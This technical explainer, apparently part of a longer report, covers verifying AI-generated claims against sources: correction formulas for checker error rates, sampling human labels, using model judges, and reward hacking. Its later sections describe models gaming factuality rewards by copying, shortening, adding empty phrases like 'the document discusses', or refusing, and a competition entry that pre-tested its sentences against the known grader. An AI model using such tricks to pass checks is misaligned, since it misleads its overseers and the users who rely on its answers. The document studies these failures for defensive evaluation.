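The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity are right for the claims being checked. *GauntletScore* lists Reader A's rates for each dataset, so we can test the formula on individual datasets using the averages of 89% and 67%.

| Dataset | Truly supported | Reader A's pass rate | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA (long answers) | 59% | 66% | 58% |
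| RAGTruth (summaries and answers) | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 80% | 66% | 59% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 31% | 39% | 10% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 90% | 94% | 109% |

The correction works almost perfectly on LFQA but gives an impossible answer on AggreFact-CNN. It moves the estimate further from the truth on nine of the 11 datasets. On ExpertQA, for example, Reader A accepts only 70% of the supported claims, and the formula wrongly counts the resulting rejections as faults in the writing.

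Error rates can also depend on which model wrote the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but in the judge's raw verdicts it was 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Estimating the rates separately for each model avoided the misleadingly narrow interval, but the new one was more than 100 points wide.

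A threshold calibrated on one dataset can also miss its error target on another. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a method calibrated on one set of mathematics problems with a 5% error target had an error rate of 14.8% on a different set.

The correction also fails if a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI agents' conversations in which a model judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. With no defects flagged, the formula can only give an estimate of zero or fewer. With the example checker, a pass rate of 100% would give (1 + 0.67 − 1) / 0.56, or an estimate that 120% of claims are supported.

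### How many claims people need to label

The rates have to be estimated by running the checker on claims that people have labelled and counting how many of each kind it gets right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated these rates for GPT-5.4 from 164 labelled pairs of review comments. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for rates of 87% and 97%. The paper then used these rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and notes that this assumes the rates are the same across all of them.

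Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The example is favourable because the corrected estimate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Their intervals for real comparisons of chatbots averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

For the checker with 89% and 67%, their variance formula gives a margin of about 8 points either way from 200 randomly chosen labels, even if the checker has judged an unlimited number of claims. If the team ignored the checker and counted the supported claims among the 200, the margin would be about 4 points. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone gave the more precise estimate for all seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to be the better choice.

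A better use of the checker is to divide the labelling by verdict. Suppose people label 100 of the claims that passed and 100 of the flagged ones, and find 96 and 60 supported. The estimate is

0.834 × 0.96 + 0.166 × 0.60 = 0.90,

with a margin of about 3.6 points. This method borrows no error rates from elsewhere, and it also estimates how many bad claims got through. But it needs new labels for every batch. The correction's advantage is that a team can reuse old labels when the share of supported claims changes, as long as the checker's two error rates stay the same. Fiedler recommends testing that on each model's output first.

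All these margins assume that the labelled claims are independent, which they rarely are. Claims in one report share a writer, a subject and often a source, so one misread paper can spoil ten claims. The formula from survey sampling that Kohli used to count effective judges applies here too. Suppose the correlation between claims in the same report is 0.2. Then 200 labels from 10 reports, with 20 claims each, are worth only

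10 × 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 42

independent labels. The same 200 labels from 40 reports, with 5 claims each, are worth 111. A team should therefore choose reports at random and label a few claims in each, giving more weight to claims from longer reports.

The interval also has to account for the grouping of pairs by paper. For its 65,704 pairs, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* repeatedly drew 82 whole papers at random, with replacement, and recalculated the result each time. Drawing individual pairs would have made the result look far more certain than it was.

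### Should a model judge take the remainder?

The rules leave many claims undecided. The argument for giving these to a model judge is that it detects far more of the support than the rules do, about twice as much in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study of numbers. If all these claims are left to people, in practice nobody may check them.

The argument against using a model as judge is that nobody can audit its errors the way they can audit a rule's. When a rule accepts a bad number, a programmer can find the condition responsible, change it, and see which earlier verdicts are affected. A judge's explanation may not reveal why it made a mistake, and rewording the prompt to fix one verdict can change others. Storing the verdicts helps only partly. For example, *GauntletScore*'s records show which reader accepted an unsupported claim, but not why. Outsiders also can't rerun its engine, because the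 code, prompts and choice of readers are secret.

A team can measure a model judge's error rate even if it can't explain how the judge decides. For someone publishing thousands of low-stakes claims, a known error rate is probably enough, and using a judge is better than leaving the claims unchecked. It is not enough for a court filing, where every citation has to be right and a person is responsible for it. In either case, the error rate has to be measured on a labelled sample of the claims that the rules couldn't settle. The rules have already removed the easy claims, so a judge's score on a general benchmark will probably overstate its accuracy on the rest.

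The results should also show which method accepted each claim. A summary of 1,000 claims from 40 reports might read: "Rules verified 230 claims, and a model judge accepted another 600. Reviewers read 200 of those 600, five from each report, and found 8 unsupported (4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%). They also read the 170 claims that neither method had accepted, and found 80 supported and 70 unsupported. They could not settle the other 20."

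## Does a check still work once systems are trained or selected to pass it?

Most of the error rates so far come from claims that weren't written to pass the check. But developers also use checks to choose between answers and to train models. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A check measures a sign that the source supports a claim, such as shared words. A model rewarded for producing that sign may learn to produce it even when the source doesn't support the claim. Researchers call this reward hacking.

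Suppose someone asks whether a drug is safe for children, and the only source is a report on a trial of 400 adults. Each answer would pass one kind of check.

| Check | Answer that passes |
|---|---|
| Catalogue lookup | "It is safe for children", citing a real paper about another drug |
| Exact match | "It is safe for children", with a genuine quotation about how the trial recruited people |
| Number match | "The drug was safe in 400 children." |
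| Word overlap | a paragraph copied from the report |
| Entailment model | "The report describes a trial of a drug." |

The check is correct to pass the copied paragraph and the trivial sentence, because the report supports them, but they are useless to the person who asked. A model also needs no special opportunity to fake a reference. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that any model asked to support a claim can produce a well-formed reference.

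### Raising a score with empty sentences

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics: four trained classifiers (SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval); QuestEval, which is based on answering questions about the texts; and GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge.

One study tested metrics on summaries that contained errors, each paired with a version that people had corrected. GPT-4 also rewrote the summaries in ways that should not affect whether the source supports them, such as replacing words with synonyms. A good metric's score should rise for the corrections and stay the same for the rewrites. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores barely changed after the corrections. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source, while leaving the error in place, raised scores on every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, often by as much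 as a real correction did.

Ramprasad and Wallace then took word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and used them to write two additions: the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, which was about as much as correcting the summary did and often more than the gap between summaries from small and large models. The additions hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores.

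Part of this increase comes from averaging. In one example, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory", 0.98 to the fragment alone, and 0.49 to the two together, which is the average of the two scores. Someone who looked at each claim's score separately would still see the 0.005. The published UniEval example fits the same pattern. But in the SummaC-Conv and AlignScore examples, the combined scores were 0.85 and 0.76, where averaging would give 0.63, so the fragment must also raise scores in some other way.

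When the source contradicted a well-known fact, GPT-4o-mini scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

### Training on entailment scores

Ramprasad and Wallace added the empty phrases by hand. A model can also learn such tricks during training, but early results with entailment rewards were fairly good. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a news summariser with 11 billion parameters. The reward was the entailment score from the large T5 classifier in *TRUE*, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Three people then rated each of 100 summaries.

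| Summariser | Classifier accepts | People accept | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Trained, strong penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Trained, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose by 31 percentage points and the share that people accepted rose by 29, so the gain was real. People also rated the summaries better at covering the important points (78%, up from 62%) and more concise, and the model did not copy long passages.

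But the classifier became much worse at finding the errors that remained. Before training, people rejected 73% of summaries and the classifier rejected 36%, so it could have caught at most half of the bad ones. After training, people rejected 43% and the classifier only 5%, so it could have caught at most one in eight. These limits are rough because the classifier scored the whole test set, while people saw only a sample and were told to reject any slight deviation.

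Some of the improvement came from leaving out information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". The smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the reference summaries. Most of the remaining errors were small additions. One summary gave a man's job as ambassador, which was true but not in the article.

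*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used an entailment model from the same source to train a 7-billion-parameter model to cite. The training rewarded sentences that the cited passages entailed, citations that helped support their sentence, and answers that contained the expected facts. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 50% to 61% on long explanatory answers, and from 51% to 66% on ExpertQA, which was not used in training.

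When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for correct facts, the model's score for finding the right items on one set of list questions fell from 17.5% to 12.6%. They also noticed that the trained models' answers stayed closer to the wording of the sources. The evidence for the gains is weaker than in the summary study because the final scores used the same kind of measures as the rewards. The researchers read answers to only 30 questions. By their percentages, 12 of the 19 citation errors they found were misreadings of the cited passages.

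### Exact match as a reward

A rule-based reward avoids the classifier's errors but works only where a program can recognise the right answer. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, created 10,000 questions with short answers and accompanying passages. For half of the questions, the passage contradicted common knowledge, so the model could not answer correctly from memory. The program gave a point if the model's short answer matched the expected one exactly.

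With this reward alone, the model learned to copy fragments from the passage, even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o's quality rating for the model's longer texts fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5 after. Si and colleagues didn't report a MiniCheck score for this version because the copied fragments made the score meaningless.

To fix this, they had the model write a long answer as well as a short one. The program then replaced the passage with the long answer and asked the model the question again. The long answer earned a point if the model could still get the right short answer from it. This raised the quality rating to 79.7. Llama 3 8B's average score on 11 tasks rose from 57.4 to 73.6 under the more lenient way of marking short answers. The share of news summaries in which MiniCheck found every statement supported rose from 64% to 74%. MiniCheck was not part of the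 reward, and Si and colleagues also cite a human evaluation in support of the method. But the second reward still tests only one fact, so it does not penalize an unsupported sentence elsewhere in the long answer.

### Copying, shortening and refusing

The clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B found supported. If copied sentences pass at a rate s_c, sentences in the model's own words pass at a rate s_a, and ρ is the share of copied sentences, the reward is

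R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a).

Human labelers judged 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences unsupported in an existing set of answers. At those rates, raising the share of copied sentences from 40% to 80% raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.96, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B, including with two common defences, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. A trivial sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

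| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length (words) | Trivial sentences | Refusals | Expected facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20.2% |

All three kinds of training raised the reward but made the answers less informative. The copying penalty stopped the copying, but the model then refused to answer most questions. Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that the answers had improved each time.

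### Writing for a known grader

A system can tailor its text to a grader without any training. The CheckThat! 2026 competition asked teams to generate fact-checking articles from supplied web pages. An entailment model compared each article with one written by a person, and a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, judged whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. The score also included the share of supplied pages that the article cited.

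*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the entry that came second of 11. It filled a fixed template with sentences taken from the web pages and introduced each one with an attribution to the website. While assembling an article, the program tested each candidate sentence with the same judge that the competition used, and tried another if the judge rejected it. Together, the attributions and the pre-checking raised the overall score from 0.496 to 0.524 on validation data. Versions in which a larger language model wrote some or all of the text scored lower.

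Galat and Rizoiu say these lessons are about the scoring, not the quality of the writing. The official results also cast doubt on the grader, which accepted only 30% of the entry's citations even though each cited sentence repeated one from the page. Problems with reading the citation format may explain some of the rejections. The winning team cited 56% of the supplied pages, while the entry cited almost all of them, and 67% of the winning team's citations passed. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winner left out citations the grader would have rejected, but they didn't test this.

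Choosing among finished answers puts less pressure on a check than training a system to pass it. Kook and colleagues used their word-overlap score to weight a vote among the search agents' eight attempts, and the weighted vote was at least as accurate as a simple majority in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. But nobody had trained these agents to increase the overlap. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, the median attempt already copied 93% of its content tokens from the documents, so training for more overlap could easily remove the differences in overlap that made the weighted vote useful.

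### Model judges under the same pressure

GPT-4o-mini resisted the empty phrases in Ramprasad and Wallace's test, but it did much worse as a training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to grade a model's medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, and trained the model on those grades. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply, while those from a more reliable reference panel rose much less and then levelled off. Using a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem but did not end it. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

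These judges graded whether responses met rubric criteria, not whether a source supported them, and the study did not include an entailment model. Still, the results suggest that a judge's resistance to a few phrases written by people is weak evidence of how reliable it will be in training. Fixed rules can fail too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models trained on reasoning tasks with automatic verifiers produced outputs that passed but avoided the intended reasoning.

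### What the remedies achieve

Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the checker does not accept it when given only the question, and fewer than half of its words are in copied runs of five or more words. Training also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from appearing next to good ones.

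Training reduced the share of unsupported sentences among those in the model's own words by a median of 38% across four models and five datasets, according to an automatic judge that was not used in the training. The number of supported sentences in the model's own words rose by a median of 46%, while copying, trivial sentences and refusals all fell. People also found an improvement for one model on one dataset, where the share of sentences they judged unsupported fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. That is a drop of a quarter, compared with the 38% drop the automatic judge found for the same model and dataset.

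A drawback of the method is that the model also refuses less often when the passages don't contain the answer. The copying test also misses close paraphrases, and the other two tests depend on the same checker, so they repeat its mistakes.

Measures of informativeness would have exposed every bad result in the table above. Length, copying and refusals are easy to count, and questions with known answers show whether the useful facts are still there. Rewarding detail alone creates another loophole, since a model can add accurate facts that are irrelevant to the question, so *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that relevance matters as well. Fixing one part of a reward can work better than making all of it stricter. In *HERALD* (2026), which studied rewards for proving that an answer rests on retrieved documents, strengthening one part of the reward was the smallest repair that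 worked, and broader changes could be weaker.

A team should also evaluate a system with a different check from the one used to train it. This catches tricks that fool only the training check, but different models often make the same mistakes. Pham and colleagues, for example, used a MiniCheck model in the reward and a smaller one among their evaluation checkers, and the two may share weaknesses.

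For that reason, people still need to read a sample of the trained system's claims, including ones that passed. Labels from before training can be badly out of date. In Roit and colleagues' study, the classifier caught at most half of the bad summaries among the originals, but at most about one in eight of the bad ones from the trained summariser.
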